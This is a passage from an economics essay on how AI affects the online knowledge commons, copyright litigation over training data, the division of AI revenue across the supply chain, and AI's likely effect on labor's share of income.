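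Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the site until late 2025 in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They used an AI model to sort a random sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The share of basic and intermediate questions fell mainly on topics with a long record on the site, where a model has also had the most material to learn from. The same analysis of 2019 to 2022 showed no such shift.

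These are shares, though, of a total that shrank a great deal. Stack Overflow received roughly 100,000 new questions in November 2022 and about a quarter as many in December 2024. At that volume, a rise from 15% to 53.8% would still leave slightly fewer advanced questions than before, so we can't conclude that programmers simply moved on to harder topics.

Losing the easy questions may not matter much, since a model can quickly tell somebody how to reverse a list and the site had already answered that question many times. The bigger loss is probably the public record of new problems. When a programmer works through a bug in new software with a chatbot, the exchange ends up in a company's logs, where other programmers can't find it and rival developers can't train on it. This is closer to enclosure than training on old posts is, because the old answers stay public while many new ones are never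 published. It is hard to say how much useful knowledge has moved this way, since only the companies can see the chats.

The decline isn't universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied Reddit communities where people ask for information and ruled out any fall larger than 3.4%, though it cites another study that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities. Perhaps people on Reddit want to hear from someone who has been in their position, while programmers mostly want code that works.

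### Wikipedia's readers and its servers

Wikipedia depends on visitors, because some of them become editors or donors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. The Foundation blamed chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly, and younger people moving to social video. The figure is approximate, because the Foundation had only just improved its methods for telling people from bots, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the other causes.

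The cost of crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) is easier to see. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centers close to readers, which makes them cheap to deliver. Crawlers read more of the obscure pages than people do, and those have to come from the main data centers. As a result, bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. In this respect the site does resemble Hardin's pasture, since a company that crawls it gets the whole benefit and the Foundation's donors pay most of the cost.

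The Foundation has responded by setting a boundary, much as Ostrom would have expected. It sells heavy users a separate high-volume feed, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers. People can still read everything for free. Selling the feed covers costs but doesn't bring back readers who no longer visit.

### Sites that shut crawlers out

Many other sites have tried to keep crawlers away altogether, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site doesn't want. Crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked 14,000 web domains that supply three large training sets. Within about a year, sites that supplied 5% of the text in one of those sets, C4, had barred AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sites in C4, the share was 28%. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles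 traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers.

*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns that these barriers also harm public, non-commercial collections of data. Many sites block both Common Crawl, the archive that supplied most of Olmo 3's training text, and the companies that use it. If developers then have to buy good data, the largest will be best able to pay.

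Companies that restrict access to online material often didn't write it. Reddit raised the price of automated access in 2023, which set off a protest by many of its communities, and licensed its content to Google early the next year. Stack Overflow agreed to a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. Users had written the posts on both sites for free, and the sites' owners made the deals. The owners resemble the English landlords who enclosed common land more closely than the AI companies do, though anyone with a browser can still read the posts.

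Much of the web never had the rules that Ostrom thought a lasting commons needed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a governed commons from open access. Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that volunteers donate for training, is a governed commons, while large datasets scraped from the web are closer to open access. Wikipedia had detailed rules about what people could add but few about how much a company could take, probably because nobody expected the question to come up.

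### Reviewers under load

Most of the evidence on low-quality machine text comes from how the affected projects have responded. According to Williams, Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable. arXiv, the preprint server that most physicists and computer scientists use, has limited how many papers people may submit. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026 because so many reports were worthless. Williams also cites an estimate that more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles were published in 2025.

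A bad report takes a minute to generate and may take a volunteer an hour to disprove, so the sender gets a small chance of a reward while someone else does the work. The same tools also help. In 2025 curl's maintainers fixed dozens of real bugs that a researcher had found with AI, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. So far there is evidence that reviewers have more work and that projects have had to restrict who can contribute, but not that the commons has got worse as a result. Williams, though, thinks the damage to volunteers' enthusiasm is already serious.

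### What American courts have decided

Whether companies may legally train on this material without permission is a separate question from whether doing so harms the commons. In the United States, the legal question depends on fair use, for which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

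Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared training to a person learning to write by reading, and held that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy books and make digital copies of them, but not to build a library from pirated ones (Loeb & Loeb, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He ruled for Meta anyway because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of that harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

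The first appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence. Ross had used thousands of *headnotes*, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a competing legal search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's system did not generate new content, a point the court stressed. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers still expect other copyright owners to test how far the court's reasoning extends.

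The largest pending dispute combines many lawsuits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that considers training fair use, calls it the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks these cases, listed a fair use hearing for 21 October 2026.

### The Anthropic settlement

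Anthropic settled the piracy claims in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, four times the $750 minimum that American law sets for ordinary infringement. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91% of the books.

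Lawyers may take up to a quarter of the fund, and the author and publisher divide the rest. If the lawyers took the full quarter and the author and publisher split the remainder evenly, the author would receive a little under $1,200 a book, before other costs.

To qualify for the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These conditions and the removal of duplicates left out most of the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded. Writers who had not registered their books objected, but the judge held that people outside the settlement had no standing to challenge it. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people without standing.

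Anthropic's settlement compensates copyright owners for piracy, not for training. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans a used copy of each book can train on the books without paying their authors. The settlement also leaves authors free to sue over the output of Anthropic's models and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward.

### Rules in Europe and Asia

Other places have written rules for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organizations and cultural institutions mine any work they can lawfully access. Anyone else, including a company, may do so unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires model developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A robots.txt file can therefore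 have legal weight in the EU, though complying with one is mostly voluntary elsewhere.

The exception may not cover everything a model does with the text. In November 2025 a Munich court of first instance held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorized the lyrics, which went beyond analysis.

Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed anyone to use copyrighted works for information analysis, even commercially, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore's 2021 law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, and contracts can't override that permission. A copyright owner who objects to training can opt out in Europe, has little say in Japan or Singapore, and may have to sue in the United States to find out whether the training was legal.

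### What copyright leaves out

Copyright protects how something is expressed, but not facts, ideas or methods, which make up most of what a model keeps from its training text. It doesn't protect style either, so an illustrator generally has no claim unless a model's output closely resembles one of her drawings.

The Ross case may have moved the border between public knowledge and private property. Nobody owns judges' opinions in the United States, but the Third Circuit held that Westlaw's brief summaries of them are copyrightable. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the *merger* doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, if there are only a few ways to state an idea, nobody can own the wording, because that would amount to owning the idea. A publisher that can own a one-sentence statement of the law has enclosed a small piece of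 public knowledge in Boyle's sense, and it did so in a case against an AI company. Five months earlier, though, the same court had found that a website was probably entitled to republish technical standards that governments had written into building codes. Ross relied heavily on that decision in its appeal, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

Much knowledge has no owner, including books whose copyright has expired, oral traditions, and trade know-how that nobody wrote down until a company recorded people at work. Other material has an owner who isn't its author. Employers generally own what their staff write on the job, so if copyright had required payment for the chats that trained the customer-support tool, the money would probably have gone to a company rather than to the agents who wrote them.

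## Who earns the money that AI brings in?

Authors and other copyright owners get only a small part of what customers spend on AI. The rest goes to a chain of companies, from the one that sells the finished service to the one that powers the data center. Several of these companies publish quarterly accounts, and Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, so we can roughly estimate how they divide a customer's payment.

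### One dollar

Suppose a law firm pays a dollar for a service that drafts contracts, and the seller of that service spends 50 cents of it on access to Anthropic's model Claude. (The 50 cents is an assumption. The share varies a lot between applications, and people who subscribe to Claude directly skip this step.)

In the first half of 2026, computing took about 55% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's adjusted operating income at $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including the shares Anthropic gives its staff. At those rates, about 27 of the 50 cents go to computing, 5 are adjusted operating profit, and the other 18 pay for everything else.

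Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud companies. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud business, AWS, made $17.8 billion in operating income on sales of $46 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39%. At that margin, AWS would keep about 10 of Anthropic's 27 cents and spend 17, though it may well earn less from such a large customer. According to Tully, chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data center's cost, so suppose 10 of those 17 cents pay for Nvidia chips. Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it would keep nearly 7 of those 10 cents.

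The electricity supplier gets very little. A current AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 2 kilowatts, which costs about 16 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting the chip costs a few dollars an hour, so power is perhaps 5% of the cloud bill.

| | Receives (cents) | Keeps as operating profit (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Application seller | 100 | varies |
| Frontier developer, at Anthropic's margin | 50 | 5 |
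| Cloud company, at Amazon's margin | 27 | 10 |
| Chip maker, at Nvidia's margin | 10 | 7 |
| Electricity supplier | 1 | under 1 |

The table spreads the cost of a chip over the years it is in use, but Nvidia gets paid when it delivers, and cloud companies are buying chips for customers they expect to have later. That is why Nvidia's operating income last quarter was more than two and a half times the combined operating income of AWS and Google's cloud business.

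The investment firm Apollo (2026) observes that profit margins in AI, unusually, rise with distance from the end user, and concludes that investors rather than customers are currently paying for the boom's profits. OpenAI fits this description. It had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue surges nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses keep growing"), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, excluding $2.6 billion of stock pay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, based on leaked accounts, that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That is more than the $13.07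 billion OpenAI took in from all its customers.

Apollo's conclusion fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic's revenue now covers its running costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that infrastructure companies took all the value from 2023 to 2025, but that model developers are starting to get a larger share. It also argues that Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could charge much more than they do, and that their lower prices leave money for other companies in the supply chain.

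### Profit now and profit later

Alphabet, which owns Google, made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had a *free cash flow* of minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on these, or 121% of the cash from its operations. Accountants spread such spending over the years the assets should last, so most of it has yet to reduce reported profit.

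Alphabet sold stock and took on debt to cover its negative free cash flow. It expects to raise its capital spending from $200 billion this year to $300 billion next year (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, although the company still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months.

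Anthropic's cash flow looks healthier because it rents equipment. It spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of the year and had a free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Nearly all of this loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, it had to record the increase as a loss.

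Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. In October, it listed contracts worth $630 billion and could not cancel about 70% of them, so it would still have to pay the cloud companies if demand fell short.

Investors have paid a high price to bet that demand will meet expectations. At the end of May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion from backers that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, Darasha reported for the news site Zawya. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion, giving those investors a paper gain of nearly 50% in six months.

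Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $67 billion and leave about $7 billion in adjusted operating income, roughly a two-hundredth of the company's $1.5 trillion price. Earning 5% a year on that price would take $75 billion in profit, more than the revenue from all four quarters.

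*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) similarly works backward from the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic to the income they imply, and considers whether these companies hope to earn more than access fees. If a model helps find a successful drug, for instance, the developer could get only what the drug company paid to use the model, or it could hold a royalty or a stake in the drug. A stake might be worth far more, but the drug company controls the trials, the approvals and the sales force, which gives it a strong bargaining position.

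Expectations can also change quickly. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the private funding rounds to a game of hot potato, in which each investor needs a later one to pay more, until pension funds and small savers buy the shares on the stock market and have nobody left to pass them to. Anthropic's growth since the paper came out makes the comparison look too harsh, but savers are exposed. Seven technology companies that invest heavily in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022, according to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

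If the bets fail, Nvidia will already have its money, and users will have had several years of AI for less than it cost to provide.

### Which rents could last?

How long any of these profits last depends on whether the company controls something that rivals can't reproduce.

Chips are the clearest case at present. If a 25% operating margin would be enough to keep Nvidia designing and selling them, it needed only $29 billion of last quarter's operating profit, and the other $48 billion or so was rent. This contradicts *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which assumes that the lasting rent comes from the trained model and the brand, because anyone can lease similar chips and competition will hold down the return on hardware. Competition may eventually do that. Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips) to slip from about 75% to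 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* ("Cash flow 'burned through'! Amazon's earnings call") that Amazon plans to sell its own Trainium chips to outside data centers from late 2027.

The huge cost of computing keeps most companies from building frontier models, but it doesn't guarantee a profit for those that do. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $2 to run for each task. With a billion tasks, the developer has to charge $5 per task to break even. If an equally good open-weight model exists, a company that runs it has no training bill and can make a profit by charging slightly more than $2. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* uses the term "commodity trap" for this situation, in which competition drives the price toward the running cost while the developer's fixed costs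 stay enormous.

Exclusive data could also protect a developer, but its customers own much of the most valuable data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that hospitals and law firms hold confidential records that model developers can't get, but can't afford to build a frontier model themselves. That gives both sides some bargaining power. Developers have more exclusive access to their users' chats and corrections. These don't seem to give a decisive advantage, though, since OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, yet Anthropic earned about two thirds more revenue in the third quarter.

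Distributing models looks like a more durable business. Amazon's Bedrock service sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, so Amazon gets paid whichever model a customer prefers. Large companies already keep their data and software with a cloud provider and would rather not open a new account elsewhere. AWS's operating margin rose 2.13 percentage points in a single quarter, and Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis attribute most of that rise to customers buying Claude through Bedrock. Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where people share open-weight models, which would give it control over an important outlet for those models.

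Customers can switch models more easily than they can switch cloud providers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several, sometimes inside a single application. Amazon sells access to competing models, so he has an interest in this forecast. Model developers also face switching costs. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move off the computing it rents from SpaceX, which also owns a rival AI developer, would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. That is less than one month of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the cost of moving probably doesn't give SpaceX much power over prices in the long run.

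Law protects some of these positions. Trade secret law helps developers keep their weights private, and patents cover parts of chip design. Trade barriers also matter. Nvidia assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers in its forecast, and its absence leaves Chinese chip makers with one fewer competitor at home. New rules could help or hurt the leaders. Zuckerman suspects that the companies are interested in having the government as a shareholder partly because they want protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

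### Prices, rivals and open weights

Only competition from other developers stops a frontier developer from charging high prices, and there are quite a few of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, measures concentration by adding up the squares of each organization's percentage share, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The producers of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some twenty equal firms. This score overstates competition for customers, because a lab that releases several good models doesn't necessarily sell much. In cloud computing, three companies hold 63% of the market.

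Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but they are good enough for many jobs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the investment firm Activant Capital lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 94.6% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 93.5%, but notes that the test has become too easy to separate good models. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many models. Its users are probably more sensitive to price than most, and activity there is a poor guide to spending because cheap models attract heavy use. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in a quarter that same summer.

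OpenAI cut the price of its latest model to win business customers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* suggests that Anthropic can withstand falling prices as long as people's use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. If the price halves every year, use must double every year to keep revenue level. Some customers will evidently pay a high price for the best model, so a developer can charge a premium while it stays ahead, much as the first firm to use a new method in Marx's *Capital* earns extra until its rivals catch up. But an AI developer must pay for another expensive model every few months to keep its lead.

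### What innovators have kept in the past

In "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology went to the companies that introduced it. He used data on productivity, prices and profits in American business from 1948 to 2001 to work out how much of their cost savings companies had passed on to customers. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

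That number comes from two estimates. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit at first, and their share shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. After ten years, an innovator would get less than 1% of the benefit that society still enjoys.

At that rate, Anthropic would have to create benefits of about $3.4 trillion a year, around 3% of world output, to earn the $75 billion a year in the earlier calculation. Either investors expect benefits on that scale, or they expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share than innovators usually have. The second is possible, because Nordhaus's figure is an average across the whole economy, and a few companies with strong patents or loyal customers have kept far more.

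Early estimates for generative AI fit the historical pattern. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered a sample of Americans money to give up generative AI for a month, and found that users wanted about $98 on average. With some 82 million users, that implies a consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for the main sellers. The sellers took in around 7% of the combined total, before costs. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the consumer surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

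These surveys give only rough estimates. People usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, which raises the estimate, and they may find it hard to put a price on a habit. The surveys also leave out benefits to businesses and any harm to people who lose work or money because of AI. But even if the true surplus were a third of the estimate, users would still have received several times as much as the sellers.

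A large consumer surplus in the early years is weak evidence of a large one later. Companies often keep prices low while they compete for customers and raise them once weaker rivals have gone. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August was on course to earn $1 billion a year from them. The advertisements bring in money from people who don't subscribe, but make those people like the product somewhat less.

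### Monopolists, feudal lords or ordinary capitalists?

Like Vercellone, several critics think the digital economy now runs on rent, but they disagree about whether it is still capitalism. The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap thinks it is. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) she describes companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google as *intellectual monopolies*. They organize research done by universities, start-ups and open-source projects, then turn the results into assets that only they can use. Their employees co-write many scientific papers with academics, but the companies share ownership of very few patents. Rikap also argues that a company can control another without buying it. Her best-known example in AI is Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, as both its investor and its main supplier of computing. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how much money can flow back to such a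 partner.

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues that capitalism has already ended, because profit and markets no longer drive the economy. *Cloud capital*, his term for the networked machines and algorithms that shape what people do, lets its owners charge rent to everyone who needs access. Businesses that sell through Amazon pay it a large cut of their sales, much as vassals paid a lord, and ordinary users work for free as "cloud serfs" whenever they post, search or rate something. He would presumably see the people who wrote the web's text as cloud serfs too.

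The French economist Cédric Durand reached a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Technoféodalisme* (2020). He stresses that people and firms become dependent on the platforms that hold their data and find it hard to leave. He argues that digital companies gain mainly by capturing more of what others produce, so they focus on extending their control at the expense of investment that would increase output.

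In "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason" (*New Left Review*, 2022), the writer Evgeny Morozov argues against describing technology companies as feudal. A feudal lord took his income by force and custom, so he could live off his peasants for generations without improving anything. Technology companies spend vast sums on research and equipment because rivals could otherwise overtake them, which is how Marx thought capitalists behave. Google also makes a product, search results, and pays for the servers and engineers that produce it. Morozov accepts that such companies take data and knowledge without paying, but says capitalism has always relied on taking things, including land and colonies, as well as on paying wages. He thinks calling this feudalism wrongly suggests a return to an older system and understates capitalism's responsibility.

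The financial evidence from 2026 favors Morozov on this point. Alphabet spent more on equipment last quarter than its operations brought in, and OpenAI lowered prices to win customers from Anthropic. Neither looks like a feudal lord collecting rent from captive customers. Varoufakis agrees that these companies invest heavily, but says they do so to own the cloud capital that will earn rent later. So the amount of investment can't settle the dispute by itself, and what happens when the building slows down matters more.

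If Varoufakis and Durand are right, we should expect the surviving companies to cut spending and raise prices without losing customers. A good sign of this would be cloud companies taking a growing share of the revenue from AI sold through them while adding little capacity. If Morozov is right, we should expect high margins to attract rivals, so that prices fall and even the leaders have to keep investing. Amazon's plan to sell chips in competition with Nvidia is an early example of such a rival.

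Rikap's theory fits either outcome better than the other theories do, because a company can invest heavily, compete with a few equals and still collect rent on knowledge that came from outside it. That also makes the theory harder to test. It would gain support if new knowledge stayed private, with developers publishing less of their research and open-weight models falling years behind. If a university or small company could keep building nearly equal models from public research, it would be hard to call the leaders intellectual monopolies, however much money they made from chips and cloud services.

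## Does AI lower labor's share of income?

The companies in the AI supply chain employ few people, so AI will affect most workers through their own employers. When a machine does part of a job, some of the income that used to go to wages may go to the machine's owner instead. The effect on labor's share of income across the whole economy depends on how easily capital can replace labor and on what people buy as machine-made goods get cheaper.

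### More capital for each worker

Economists often describe an economy as if it were one big firm that makes output *Y* from capital *K* (machines, buildings and software) and labor *L*:

*Y* = *A* [ *αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

*A* measures overall efficiency and *α* measures how much production relies on capital. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is a number for how easily capital replaces labor. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then:

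capital's share / labor's share = [*α*/(1 − *α*)] × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

So if capital per worker becomes *m* times as large, the ratio of the two shares changes by a factor of *m*^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose labor gets 60% of income, so the ratio of capital's income to labor's is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker doubles. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the ratio is multiplied by about 1.26 and rises to 0.84. Labor's share falls to 1/1.84, or 54%. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares don't change. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio halves, and labor's share rises to 75%.

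| σ | Output per worker | Labor's share | Pay per worker | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75% | 94 | 31 |
| 1 | 132 | 60% | 79 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 135 | 54% | 73 | 61 |

Pay rises in every case, even when labor's share of income falls. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 0.5, doubling the capital stock lowers owners' total income from it, because extra capital adds little without more labor to use it.

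The hammer comparison comes from the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, put σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labor, at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined. With σ below 1, investment should have raised labor's share, but the American share has fallen since about 2000.

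These estimates also describe earlier machines. The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, and that economy-wide σ will rise as firms adopt them.

### Which tasks machines do

The formula above holds technology fixed while the amount of capital grows, but AI also changes what capital can do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model this kind of change by treating production as many tasks, some of which firms give to people and some to machines.

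Imagine 100 tasks, each of which always receives 1% of total spending. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so labor's share is 60%. AI then takes over 10 of the human tasks and labor's share falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *displacement effect*.

Firms automate to save money, so goods get cheaper and output grows. This *productivity effect* raises demand for workers in the tasks they still do. Pay per worker equals labor's share times output per worker. Suppose output per worker is 100 and automation cuts labor's share from 60% to 50%. Output per worker then has to reach 120 to keep pay at 60. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced, output per worker might rise to 105, and pay would fall to 52.5. If AI is far cheaper and output per worker reaches 140, pay rises to 70. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind of technology "so-so" automation, and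 it threatens pay more than automation that saves firms much more money.

Labor's share can also recover, because economies create new tasks. If 10 old machine tasks become obsolete and 10 new ones appear that only people can do, the share goes back to 60%. In one set of simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labor share settles near 40% without new tasks and near 60% with them.

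Past machines were built for particular jobs, so only people could do a new task until somebody designed a machine for it. A general-purpose AI model may be able to do a new task soon after the task appears. For example, writing detailed grading rubrics for AI models is a task from the last few years, and developers already use other models for some of this work.

### Can wages rise while the share falls?

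In the task model, wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, and Autor and Kausik argue that they usually do. They write the wage as labor's share times output per hour, so a fall in the share lowers the wage directly but can raise it indirectly if the added automation makes each hour more productive. They estimate that the indirect effect is larger in all twelve countries they studied. By their estimate, the falling American share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6%.

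These estimates look fragile. They use the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros, and assume that efficiency, *A*, stays the same when the labor share changes. What that assumption implies depends on the unit used for capital. Capital per hour is less than a thousand dollars, so measuring it in thousands makes the logarithm negative and turns the main part of the estimated gain into a loss. The general point doesn't depend on these estimates, since wages rise whenever output per worker grows proportionately more than labor's share falls.

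Autor and Kausik's result assumes competitive markets. They expect that if labor's share falls because firms have gained the power to charge more or pay workers less, wages will fall too, with no productivity gain to make up for it.

An average wage can hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. As AI gets more productive, the pay of people it can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, falls in absolute terms. Pay grows as fast as the economy for doctors and teachers, who use AI but don't compete with it, and faster for the engineers who build it. If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more, adoption slows, and the workers AI can replace lose less.

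In the competitive version of Jackson and Kanik's model, people make the AI and there is no other capital, so all income goes to workers. AI can therefore make some workers poorer while labor's share stays at 100%, which means a steady labor share doesn't rule out harm to workers.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) treats AI as a kind of capital and finds that it raises the average wage unless it can replace labor much more easily than the usual estimates suggest. Prakken would presumably answer that those estimates don't apply to AI agents.

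### If machines could do all the work

The long-run dispute starts from the assumption that AI and robots will eventually be able to do any job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in that case. He assumes that computers can copy any kind of human work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

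Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy or doing science, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality. Growth can continue indefinitely without more supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work. Any bottleneck work left to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy, so it would become worthwhile to use computers for it too. Computers would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

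People still earn wages because every hour they work saves computing power that is useful elsewhere. For the same reason, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the job. Suppose an economy's workers together do as much as 60 units of computing power, and its computers provide another 40. Workers get 60% of income. If the computers grow to 940 units, workers get 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, with the same pay as before. Labor's share also falls in Marx's example of shrinking necessary labor, because pay keeps buying the same goods while output multiplies.

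By Restrepo's rough figures, a human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. If computing power tripled every year, computers would catch up in about ten years on the lower estimate for the brain and about fifteen on the higher one. These dates only illustrate how quickly a large gap can close, since computers that matched the brain's raw speed would not necessarily be able to do its work.

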